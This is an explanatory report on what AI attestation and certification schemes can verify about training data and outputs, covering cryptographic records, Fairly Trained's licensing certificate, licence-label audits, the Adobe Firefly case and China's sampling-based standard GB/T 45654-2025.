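# Attestation and Certification of AI Training Data and Outputs: What Such Schemes Can and Cannot Verify

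## What is certified, by whom, and on what evidence

In an AI attestation or certification scheme, someone formally states what data went into a model or where a model's output came from, so that others can rely on the statement. Developers issue such statements about their own models, outside bodies issue them for a fee, and cameras and computer chips now produce them automatically. Some courts and legislatures require them. The schemes take their vocabulary from product testing and financial auditing and some of their methods from cryptography. The evidence behind the statements varies widely between schemes.

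If a company says it trained its language model only on licensed text, an outsider checking this claim would need to see a list of the texts, a licence for each, and some evidence that whoever granted the licence had the right to do so. The outsider would also need evidence that the model was trained on the listed texts, since a company can license some texts and train on others. Even that would not show that the company used no other text, which would need separate evidence.

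Publishing a training corpus lets anyone inspect it, but doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) released 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, the filtered mixture used for training, and the two resulting models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nobody can determine the training text by looking at those parameters, so a certifier must either trust the team's account, which there is no particular reason to doubt, or have someone repeat the training. Licence labels can also be wrong. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and that rights information on the open internet is often missing or impossible to verify. Mullin was arguing against a California bill that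 would make developers list the registered works they train on, but anyone who wants to certify a licence faces the same problem.

### Who makes the statement

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that something has demonstrably met specified requirements. AI engineers use *attestation* more broadly to mean a signed statement by a person, firm or device that a claim is true. *Certification* is a third party's decision that something meets published criteria, and the public usually sees it as a certificate or mark. An *audit* gathers and tests the evidence on which an attestation or certification rests. A certificate can rest on very little auditing, which is more worrying than an audit that leads to no certificate.

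*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, puts these activities in order. One party sets requirements, evidence is gathered and judged against them, and only then does anyone attest. Slides from NIST present the sequence as questions: how should something perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and will it still perform that way next week? The last question is hard to answer for AI because a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name.

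A developer's statement about its own model is a first-party attestation, which ISO/IEC call a declaration. It stays first-party if the developer pays a consultant to make it and controls the consultant's work. A customer or a regulator acting for users counts as a second party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user, though it does have a financial interest in the assessment, according to the NIST slides. *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reserves "audit" for independent evaluations. Under its definition, an audit may do no more than verify a developer's claims.

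A machine's statement doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a developer's training job and records the input files, settings, software environment and resulting model as it runs. Some chips can similarly sign a statement about the software they have loaded. The attraction is that the developer no longer writes the record. But somebody still operates the platform, and its record covers only the training step, so it can show that a particular file was used but not that the publisher was paid.

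Buyers of certificates may overlook ISO/IEC's caution that an attestation does not, by itself, give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. Any penalty for a false attestation has to come from a contract, a statute or a court.

### From data to answer

*Lineage* is the record of what happened to data: its sources, copies, filters and uses. *Provenance* includes lineage and also covers origin, ownership and rights. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that for a model built on a web crawl, the lineage question of which addresses the data came from matters less than the provenance question of whether the content was obtained lawfully. One of their examples is The Pile, a public 825-gibibyte English corpus that included Books3, a collection taken from a pirate library. A developer who trained on The Pile could keep flawless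 lineage records that correctly named Books3, but those records would not help establish a right to the books.

Records can accumulate at every stage. During collection a developer copies text from web crawls, archives and licensed suppliers, and can keep the addresses, the dates and the contracts. Filtering programs then remove duplicates, junk and unwanted material, leaving behind the filtering code and counts of what it dropped. In training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of text and nudges the parameters towards better predictions. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training run can put on record:

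- the datasets, their versions and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the surrounding software
- settings such as the learning rate and the random seeds
- the type of chip and its drivers
- start and end times, a fingerprint of the logs, and fingerprints of the finished files

A developer can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters (or "weights") at one moment in training. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often to make it follow instructions, and the fine-tuning records should name the starting model. At release, the developer can publish a fingerprint of the final weights. When a system looks up documents before answering, Darapaneni and colleagues want the record of each answer to include the user's prompt, the retrieved text, the template that combined the two, and the model's configuration.

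These records make up an *audit trail*, which, if kept, lets someone reconstruct later what was done, when and by whom. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) favoured keeping records throughout a system's development and deployment and for some years afterwards. Among commenters, the law firm DLA Piper suggested three years, and a group of music-industry bodies at least seven. Another commenter, Audit AI, instead proposed a minimum quantity, enough to retrain the model. This standard is demanding, but it is the one that would let an outsider with enough computing power check the history by repeating it.

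### Six claims

Carnahan and Phelps warn about standards that miss their object. If the aim is confidence in the electrical safety of a coffee pot, a standard that covers the cord and ignores the heating element will not do. AI certificates invite the same mistake, because a phrase like "responsibly trained" can run together several claims that need different evidence:

1. The data came from the stated source, and the developer had the right to use it.
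2. The data has the stated content, for instance no more than a set share of illegal material.
3. The account of the data is complete, and the developer used nothing else.
4. The model now serving customers is the model that the statement describes.
5. A given text or image came from the stated model, camera or person.
6. What the text or image conveys is true.

Contracts provide evidence about the first claim, and a reader with access to the files can test the second by sampling them. Completeness is harder to verify because it requires showing that nothing undeclared was used. A developer can support an *inclusion claim*, that a given item went into training, by producing the item and the record of its use. Producing records does not support an *exclusion claim*, that a given item or anything undeclared stayed out, in the same way, because the developer may have withheld other records.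 An observer who saw everything that entered training would help, as would a calculation that rules out extra data.

Exclusion claims can have high stakes. Authors sued the AI company Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the parties settled for $1.5 billion. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a declaration rather than a certification, because Anthropic is vouching for itself.

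The fourth claim matters because most customers don't have a copy of the model. They send a question over the internet and receive text, and the company may be serving different weights from the ones an auditor examined. As for the last two claims, proof of origin does not establish truth. A camera can faithfully record a staged scene, and the right model can produce a citation to a court case that never existed.

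### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Much of the technical work on these claims uses a few cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file changes. Here are two tiny files and the first eight characters of the 64-character hash that a common function, SHA-256, gives for each:

| File | Contents | Hash begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
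| A | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| B | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

Two files that differ by a single full stop have hashes with no visible resemblance. Hashes are therefore very good for showing that two people hold the same file, but poor for showing that they hold the same work. A developer who screens training data against a list of forbidden hashes will catch only exact copies and will miss a pirated novel with one extra space.

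Suppose the company then lists both hashes, writes "licensed" beside each, and adds a *digital signature*, which is a code computed from the list and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly these bytes. If a stranger alters file B, its hash no longer matches the one on the list, and if they alter the list too, the signature check fails.

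Every check would still succeed if the company had never had a licence for file B. The hash would match because B is the file on the list, and the signature would be valid because the company did sign the word "licensed". The checks would also succeed if the company had never trained on file A, or had trained on a third file that it left off the list. A valid signature proves which key approved which bytes and, with some outside assurance about who holds the key, who signed them, but it doesn't prove that the signed statement is true.

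That limit applies to some of the more ambitious proposals. *TAIBOM* (2025) sets out signed, versioned dataset records with licence and timestamp fields, and contrasts them with model cards, the descriptive documents that developers publish alongside models. The signed records are better because nobody can quietly edit them later, but the licence field still holds whatever the signer typed. *AIBoMGen* warns that without "cryptographic verification or external oversight" model cards remain self-declared statements. The "or" seems too generous, since it implies that cryptographic verification alone would be enough, and a statement is still self-declared after a signature fixes its author.

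Signatures also depend on the cryptography remaining secure. In December 2026 the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptographic security "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A *commitment* is a published value, often a hash, that fixes data or model weights before anyone checks them, without revealing them. If a company publishes the hash of its dataset on Monday, it cannot alter the dataset unnoticed before an audit on Friday. Anyone who guesses the hidden data can confirm the guess against a plain hash, so careful schemes mix in a random number first. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to both the dataset and the weights and supplies a cryptographic proof that training on that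 dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then query the committed data. Without the proof, a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. The survey calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving a single answer, because training is long, often randomised and a vastly larger computation.

### How certification entered AI policy

Policymakers came to certification through a broader concern that outsiders had to take developers at their word. In April 2023, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked which measures could give "reliable evidence to external stakeholders" that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. It drew more than 1,400 comments. NTIA's response, the *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), described accountability as a chain in which developers release information, independent evaluators test it,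 and regulators, courts or customers impose consequences. Certification belongs in the middle of that chain, where it condenses an evaluation into a result that a buyer can use without repeating the work.

One argument for certification was that companies should bear the burden of proof. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quoted three advocacy groups who wanted companies to prove their products harmless, so that the job would not fall to under-resourced agencies or to the people harmed. NTIA thought a voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market if it was rigorous and independent enough. It judged compulsory certification of every AI system impractical, and noted concerns that licensing would protect large incumbents from start-ups. It eventually recommended mandatory independent evaluation or certification for some high-risk systems in some circumstances.

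Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, compared audits of AI systems to the financial audits of public companies (Roll Call, *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024). Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the country should be hiring more AI developers rather than "more auditors and lawyers", and preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster (ITIF, *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report*, 2024). Neither argument addresses the fact that auditors of training data in 2024 still lacked some of the tools they needed, whereas financial auditors had ledgers and bank statements to work from. Alongside certification, NTIA recommended research into reliable tools for assessing, among other things, what materials developers had trained their systems on.

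The latest federal arrangement largely matches Omaar's preference. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Under ISO/IEC's definition of an audit, the requirements are settled before the auditor starts work, but the companies' minimum internal standards are not due until 31 January, a month after the hiring deadline. None of the dated commitments mentions training data.

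## Fairly Trained: certifying that training data was licensed

Fairly Trained is a non-profit that certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission to use the training data. Ed Newton-Rex, a computer scientist and composer, launched it in January 2024. He had left Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in November 2023 because the company trained on artists' work without asking them. Fairly Trained's third-party certification covers only the first of the six claims, that the developer had the right to use the data.

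Nine companies, eight of them in music or audio, held the certificate when Fairly Trained launched. Fairly Trained said it would not certify any model whose developer relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent, or on a similar exception. A developer could therefore be refused even if courts found its copying lawful, because certification depends on permission.

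### From application to certificate

Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all the training data must fall into one of four categories:

- data that a supplier with the necessary rights has provided under contract, for use in training
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain globally
- data that the developer fully owns

The word "globally" narrows the third category, since a book can be free to copy in one country and still under copyright in another. If a developer builds on somebody else's model, or uses one to generate training data, that model has to meet the same conditions.

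The developer also needs a "robust process" for due diligence, including thorough checks on whether its suppliers hold the rights they are selling. It needs another robust process for recording which data it used in each training run. The criteria do not define "robust".

An applicant fills out a short online form, then sends a written submission and pays a submission fee. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. A successful applicant then pays an annual fee, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year. Prices depend on the company's revenue:

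| Annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 |
| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 |
| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 |

Even the largest company would pay only $6,500 in its first year, which wouldn't buy much forensic work. Fairly Trained collects the annual fee, which is three to twelve times the submission fee, only if it approves the application. That gives it a financial reason to approve applicants, though there is no sign that this has influenced its decisions.

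Between evaluations, Fairly Trained relies on each company to report any change in its practices that would disqualify it from certification, and then rescinds the certificate. Fairly Trained also reserves the right to withdraw a certificate without a refund if new information emerges.

Certification is more complicated for products built from several models. An image generator might combine a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, with a U-Net, which forms the picture, and an autoencoder, which converts between full-size and compressed images. Each may have been trained on different data, and some may come from other companies. Developers could already have a single model certified before summer 2024, but since then, according to Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, those that do so receive a separate badge and must tell users which parts of the system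 are certified and which are not. The first two such developers were Jen, for the audio models in its music generator, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models.

RightsTech's *‘Fairly Trained’ debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024) presented the change as a tightening. It did tighten disclosure, since a company can no longer earn a badge for its autoencoder without disclosing that its text encoder learned from scraped captions. But a product can still carry the individual-model badge and contain a model that would fail certification, as long as the company tells its users.

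Fairly Trained had announced certifications for 16 companies by summer 2024: nine at launch, five more that March, then Jen and Kits AI. None is a leading AI developer. An undated version of Fairly Trained's public list has 13 names and omits Jen, Kits AI and Bria, an image company from the original nine, so the current number is uncertain. Because the list gives no dates or reasons, a buyer who doesn't find a company on it cannot tell whether its certificate lapsed, Fairly Trained withdrew it, or the list is out of date.

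### What the reviewer sees

Fairly Trained's reviewers work from documents and answers to written questions. In *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, an early 2024 interview in Scientific American, Newton-Rex said the questions mainly cover what the training data is and which internal processes keep employees from using other data. Reviewers also want to be confident that the company has the licences it needs. Newton-Rex described much of the process as "trust-based" and said, "We don't come in and dive into your systems."

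The published process lists no inspection of the corpus, even by sampling, although sampling is the core of a Chinese national standard. It also lists no check that the released weights came from the corpus the developer described. Developers must have a process for keeping records, but the criteria don't require them to hand the records over.

Suppose a company licenses 500,000 songs from a catalogue owner, scrapes another two million, and trains on all of them. It sends Fairly Trained the real contract, an accurate description of the 500,000 songs and a sensible data policy, but leaves out the scraped songs. A reviewer who has only these documents has nothing to check them against. The company could still be caught if its answers to follow-up questions revealed the scraping, an employee talked, or a songwriter recognised a tune in the model's output.

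Newton-Rex thought trust was adequate for now because companies that train without permission "are pretty open about it". This was reasonable in early 2024. A few months earlier, Stability AI had told the US Copyright Office that AI development was fair use, and a company that says this publicly has little reason to pretend it licenses its training data.

A dishonest developer now has more to gain from a false application than it did when Newton-Rex designed the scheme. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against an AI company that copied protected material to build its training data. Permission has also become a selling point. In *Guilt-free AI?*, McEvoy (2026) found talk of ethics and responsibility throughout the music AI business, including at Suno,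 a music generator whose makers admit they trained early models on vast amounts of music scraped without permission.

### How licences get lost

An honest applicant can also be mistaken about which rights it holds, because much of the information it would check is missing or false. Official registers only partly solve this problem. As Mullin pointed out in Techdirt, a software company can register copyright in its code without revealing the code, so a developer cannot always compare the code it has scraped with registered code.

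The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, has measured how bad the licence information is. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences reported in its paper, on the code-hosting site GitHub, on the model- and dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, and in the index Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code.

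The annotators sorted the datasets by permitted use: commercial, non-commercial, academic only, or unspecified if they found no licence. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest. They then compared their categories with those on the three sites:

| Site | No licence shown | Same category as the annotators | More permissive than the annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
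| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The columns overlap. The last column includes restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence, so it overstates how often the sites displayed a wrong licence. For a developer selling a product, it matters more how often the sites listed restricted datasets as available for commercial use. The paper's annotators found 432 datasets whose creators limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these (28%) as available for commercial use, GitHub listed 58, and Papers with Code listed 7. Longpre and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

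The annotators still found no licence for about 30% of the datasets. For these, nobody can tell whether the creators meant to impose no conditions or forgot to state them.

Copying makes the problem worse because developers combine datasets into collections, which others fold into larger ones. In the audit, the xP3x collection contains 467 datasets and Flan contains 450. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to trace the text to its original sources. Roughly a third of the licences have a "share-alike" clause, which requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms. If a collection contains two incompatible share-alike licences, anyone releasing it has no clear way to comply with both. Longpre and colleagues cite one of Longpre's own earlier collections as an example. They also found that people who repackage data frequently replace share-alike terms with stricter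 or looser ones.

Even the corrected labels are weak evidence of who owns the underlying text. The annotators checked what dataset creators had declared, and Longpre and colleagues caution that most creators assume they own their datasets. If someone scrapes restaurant reviews, tidies them up and attaches a commercial licence, the annotators would record the dataset as commercial. Finding out whether the reviewers or the website agreed would require a separate, case-by-case check.

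*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, followed licences further downstream. It traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 28,724 of them, all three items carried a common permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow almost any reuse, provided that the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. Scans found that 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. When a dataset had both, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its notice. Applications kept the notices of properly documented models just 6% of the time.

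These percentages look worse than Longpre's, but the fault is milder. Someone who chose "MIT" from a menu presumably meant to give permission, whereas a commercial label on a non-commercial dataset contradicts its creator. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text, reuse may fall outside the licence and back under ordinary copyright, though courts may disagree. It is more discouraging for a certifier that they could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models, about a quarter, to any identifiable training dataset, so nobody could check the data licences for the rest.

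This affects Fairly Trained's second category, data under a suitable open licence. A developer can comply in good faith by relying on a hosting site's licence label, but that label may be wrong. Adequate due diligence would require checking the creator's own licence for each dataset, as the annotators did.

Contracts have a similar weakness, because a supplier can sell permissions that it doesn't have. Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent and doesn't require the developer to ask individual musicians or photographers. The American Federation of Musicians is now disputing the labels' authority to give that consent. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), from the artists' advocacy site The Trichordist, reports that the union launched a campaign in October 2026 demanding that musicians be able to approve or reject AI uses of their performances. The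 union was about to resume contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records.

If the union is right that owning a recording's copyright doesn't give the owner the power to license the performance on it, a developer could have a genuine contract with a major label and still lack the rights it paid for. Fairly Trained says it doesn't intend its rule to end the debate over creators' consent. But the rule suits the labels, and Universal publicly welcomed the scheme at its launch.

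### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that another model generated. It breaks the data's lineage, and better licence labels would not fix this. Suppose model A was trained on a million pirated novels and then generated short stories, on which a second developer trained model B. B's records can correctly name A as the source of every story. B's corpus contains no pirated novels, but they shaped every story that A generated. To judge B's data, a certifier would need A's training records, which A's developer might not disclose.

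Developers were already doing this widely in 2023. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's terms of use accounted for 12.3% of all licences, second only to one Creative Commons licence. Those terms forbid using the output to develop competing models. It is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated, and in the meantime people have ignored them. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that WizardCoder's developers licensed the model for commercial use after training it on OpenAI output.

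Fairly Trained also applies its criteria to any model that generated training data. This rule seems right but demanding, since any model that generated data for that model would have to qualify too, and so on for each earlier model.

### Adobe Firefly

Adobe's image generator Firefly is a useful test of the rule because its training data looked unusually clean. Adobe released it in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the internet. The company said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had also used AI-generated images, including some from those rivals, and had never made this clear in its many presentations on Firefly's safety.

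The AI images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. The article traces the story to statements in Adobe's own Discord group; no auditor had found the images. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, and Adobe used them for training. Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* reports that Adobe paid bonuses to some of these contributors. They had to label such work as AI-made but did not have to name the generator, according to MarketBeat (2024).

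Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* quotes an Adobe spokesperson's reply that every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including "a very small subset" made with AI, goes through rigorous moderation. The spokesperson said this process keeps out intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters and logos, and references to artists' names. As described, these checks concern only what an image contains, so a Midjourney landscape with no logo in it would pass regardless of what Midjourney was trained on.

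The moderation may also have failed by its own standards. Creative Bloq reproduced a social media post whose author said that many of the AI images still had artists' names from the prompts in their metadata, including the names of artists who were suing Stability AI. This is one person's allegation, but Adobe could have checked it.

Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who works on copyright and advertising law, said the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of her remarks, *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), she also said Adobe had no duty to disclose its training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. But she thought the practice undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. "Commercially safe" refers to the customer's legal exposure, so a model can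 be commercially safe even if it was trained on images from another model that learned from artists' work without their consent.

The version of Firefly that Bloomberg described would have failed Fairly Trained's published criteria. The images arguably passed the contract test because Adobe had licences from the contributors, although Midjourney's terms prohibit using its images to train AI, which casts doubt on whether the contributors could grant those licences. But the images failed the clause on synthetic data, which requires any model that generated training data to meet the same standard. Midjourney did not meet it because it was trained on scraped pictures. Adobe could not have shown that the unnamed generators qualified either, because it had never asked which ones they were.

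It is less clear that the process would have caught the problem. Adobe could truthfully have described its corpus as licensed images from Adobe Stock, and Fairly Trained accepts stock libraries as suppliers. The reviewer would have had to ask whether the library included AI-generated pictures and rely on the answer. Contributors had marked their AI images, so anyone with access to the database could have counted them in minutes, but the published process does not provide for such access.

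### The case for a trust-based label

Despite these gaps, the certificate helps customers find licensed models, which was difficult before it existed, and gives developers who paid for data a way to show that they did. The criteria also give the label a fixed meaning, which "ethical" lacks in the marketing that McEvoy describes. A model does not qualify if its developer relies on fair use, however responsible the company claims to be.

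The scheme has also helped answer the objection that nobody can build a language model this way. In the early 2024 interview, Newton-Rex said he knew of no large language model that could qualify. By March, Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* named one, 273 Ventures' KL3M. The certificate does not cover how well KL3M performs, so a developer can still argue that the best models need more text than anyone can license.

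A written submission also gives others a specific claim to hold against the company later. If a developer tells a certifier in writing which data it used, a former employee's emails or a file list disclosed in a lawsuit could contradict it, whereas advertising "responsible AI" is too vague to be proved false. The record-keeping duty helps too, because a company that promised to document every training run would struggle to explain missing records. But the published process doesn't provide for outsiders to read the submissions, and its only penalty is loss of the certificate.

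Fairly Trained could make these records harder to rewrite, at almost no cost, by asking each applicant for a cryptographic commitment to its complete list of training files. A company that was later sued could not then change the list without detection. Ruling out that a company had omitted scraped songs from the original list would require proof that the model's weights came only from the listed files.

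## China's sampling standard for training data and outputs

A certifier with access to a developer's files can check a random sample and count the bad ones. Fairly Trained's published process does not include this step, but a Chinese national standard is based on it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025, sets pass marks for the content of training data and for a finished model's answers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), the companion standard GB/T 45652-2025, covers the handling of training data in more detail.

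The main standard is primarily for generative AI services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so companies could in principle ignore it. But they need to file such services with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the standard supports this filing, according to its introduction. Companies that want their filings accepted therefore have a strong reason to comply.

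Developers must file their algorithms with the central regulator and their generative AI services with its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's public notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Products that call a model already on file register with local offices instead, and 955 had done so. Products already online must display the model's name and number, but the notice doesn't require them to display test results.

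### What counts as a bad item

Both standards treat an item of data as "illegal and unhealthy" if it carries any of 29 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.

Much of the list, such as the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, would be familiar to content moderators in any country, but it also includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content "harming the national image". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the companion standard's March 2024 draft, that the definition of safety extends to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Developers who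 use foreign training data must also combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data.

A model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. Assessors ask at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also ask at least 300 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model's answers must be acceptable.

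The score for training data weights every risk equally. A video of child abuse and an insult about somebody's home province each count as one bad item. If a corpus scores 96%, a reader can't tell from the score what the other 4% contains.

The 29 risks also include intellectual property infringement, so the result depends heavily on how strictly an assessor interprets that risk. If every article copied without permission counted as bad, an ordinary web crawl would probably fail by a wide margin. Developers who pass presumably interpret the clause more narrowly, but an outsider who knows only that a corpus passed cannot tell which interpretation was used.

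The political categories are also hard to score consistently because they require subjective judgments, for example about whether a critical news report harms the national image. If two reviewers disagree about one item in fifty, their scores can differ by two percentage points, which is more than three times the margin of sampling error in the main test.

### The tests

The numerical tests at the centre of the main standard are these:

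| What the assessor checks | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each data type | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by machine | 10% of each data type | 98% free of listed risks |
| Collection records for self-collected data | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
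| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by machine, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of listed risks |

The data types are text, images, audio and video, so a developer whose model handles all four has to pass four manual checks of 4,000 items each.

The 5% limit on sources and the 90% threshold for answers are requirements in the standard's main text. The other tests are in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for Reference", so there is some room to use different methods. The companion standard includes the same manual and machine checks in its main text, but there the assessor draws the 4,000 items from the training data as a whole.

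The 4% allowance for a finished corpus is stricter than the 5% limit for a source. If every source were just under its limit, the combined data would fail unless the developer cleaned it first. The main standard requires developers to filter all training data before use, with keywords, classifiers (models that sort items into categories) or manual spot checks.

### What 4,000 items can show

Suppose an assessor draws 4,000 texts at random and finds 160 bad ones. That is exactly 4%, so the corpus passes. Another draw would give a slightly different count, and the usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

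√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points

About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, so the assessor can be fairly confident that between 3.4% and 4.6% of the corpus is bad.

This margin hardly depends on the size of the corpus. A random 4,000 items measure ten billion texts about as precisely as they measure ten million, which is why sampling is so attractive for AI training data (and why financial auditors test a sample of invoices). The chance of passing the manual check falls steeply as the true rate passes 4%:

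| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

A reviewer spending five seconds on each item could check 4,000 in under six hours. This is a very good test for so little work. It would work equally well for other common faults a reviewer can recognise, such as duplicated text or missing source addresses.

A clean sample of 4,000 items is only weak evidence that the corpus contains no bad items. If a share *p* of the corpus is bad, the chance that all 4,000 sampled items are clean is (1 − *p*)^4,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.075%. An assessor who finds no bad items can say, at 95% confidence, only that the bad share is below about 0.075%. In a corpus of one billion items, that allows for up to about 750,000 bad ones.

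The main standard's check on personal information has this limit. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and any personal information they find must have the person's consent or another legal basis. One violation means failure. If 0.1% of the items in the corpus break the rule, the sample will include at least one violation about 98% of the time. If 0.01% break it, the sample will contain none about two times in three, even though a billion-item corpus would hold 100,000 violations.

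### When a classifier does the checking

The machine check covers far more data. Ten per cent of a billion items is 100 million, which is a large enough sample to make the sampling error nearly zero. A larger sample does not, however, correct the classifier's own mistakes.

Suppose 4% of the items are bad and the classifier catches half of them, with no false alarms. It flags 2% of the items, so the corpus passes at exactly 98%. The drafters may have had something like this in mind, since the machine check allows half as many bad items as the manual one. But the two limits match only if the classifier catches half of the bad items. A classifier that catches a fifth of them would also flag 2% of a corpus that was 10% bad, and that corpus would pass too.

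A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless items would cause a clean corpus to fail, so a developer has an incentive to choose a lenient classifier. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for classifiers.

The check is even less reliable if the developer has already used the same classifier to clean the data, and the standard does not require a different one. If a corpus of 100 million items contains 8 million bad ones and the classifier catches half of them, filtering leaves 4 million bad items among the remaining 96 million, or about 4.2%. If the developer then runs the same classifier on a tenth of the remaining items, the corpus will score 100%, because the classifier misses every bad item that is left.

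The manual check is a partial defence, since the filtered corpus in this example would still fail it about two times in three. An assessor could also estimate the classifier's miss rate directly by running it on the bad items that the human reviewers had found and counting how many it missed. The standard doesn't require that comparison, although it would take almost no extra work.

### Testing the answers

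The 90% pass mark for outputs allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. The margin of error, about 1.9 points, applies to the model's expected score on the whole question bank. The bank isn't a sample of what ordinary users ask, so the score doesn't measure how often they get a bad answer.

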